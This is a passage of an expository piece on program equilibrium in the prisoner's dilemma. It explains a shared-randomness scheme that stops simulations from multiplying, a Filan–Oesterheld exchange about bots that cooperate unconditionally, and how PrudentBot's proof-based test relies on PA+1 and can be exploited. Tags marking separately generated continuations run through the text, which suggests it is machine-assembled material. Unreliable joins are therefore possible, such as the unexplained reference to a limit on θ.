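Games with three or more players cause another problem, because new runs can start faster than old ones finish. A program that runs two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is almost two when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues' solution requires a common source of randomness that gives all players the same sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is less than ε, a program chooses its move without running anything. Otherwise it removes that number and runs the programs with the rest of the sequence, so all the simulations stop at the same number.

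Filan objects that Grounded cooperates with `return Cooperate`, and so gets 3 when it could get 4. Oesterheld replies that an unconditional cooperator may be part of a cleverer plan. For example, the player who submitted it might have chosen at random between `return Cooperate` and a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with `return Cooperate`. If both are equally likely, an opponent that defects against `return Cooperate` gets 4 from that program but at most 1 from the other. It averages at most 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating with both.

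PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. `return Cooperate` passes PrudentBot's first test but fails the second, because it also cooperates with `return Defect`, so PrudentBot defects and gets 4. The second test needs PA+1. To prove that FairBot defects against `return Defect`, PrudentBot must rule out that FairBot finds a false proof of cooperation, and PA cannot rule that out.

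The limit on θ also comes from this test. Grounded defects against `return Defect` with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and PrudentBot requires a defection probability of at least 0.99, Grounded fails the test. PrudentBot then defects, and Grounded cooperates only 5% of the time. If PrudentBot requires only 0.95, both always cooperate.

Oesterheld nevertheless calls PrudentBot's approach "much more hacky" than checking whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. PrudentBot checks only how the opponent treats `return Defect`, and the opponent may treat other defecting programs differently. For example, a program might defect against the exact text `return Defect` and cooperate with everyone else. PrudentBot cooperates with this program and gets 3, although `return Defect` with one extra space would get 4.
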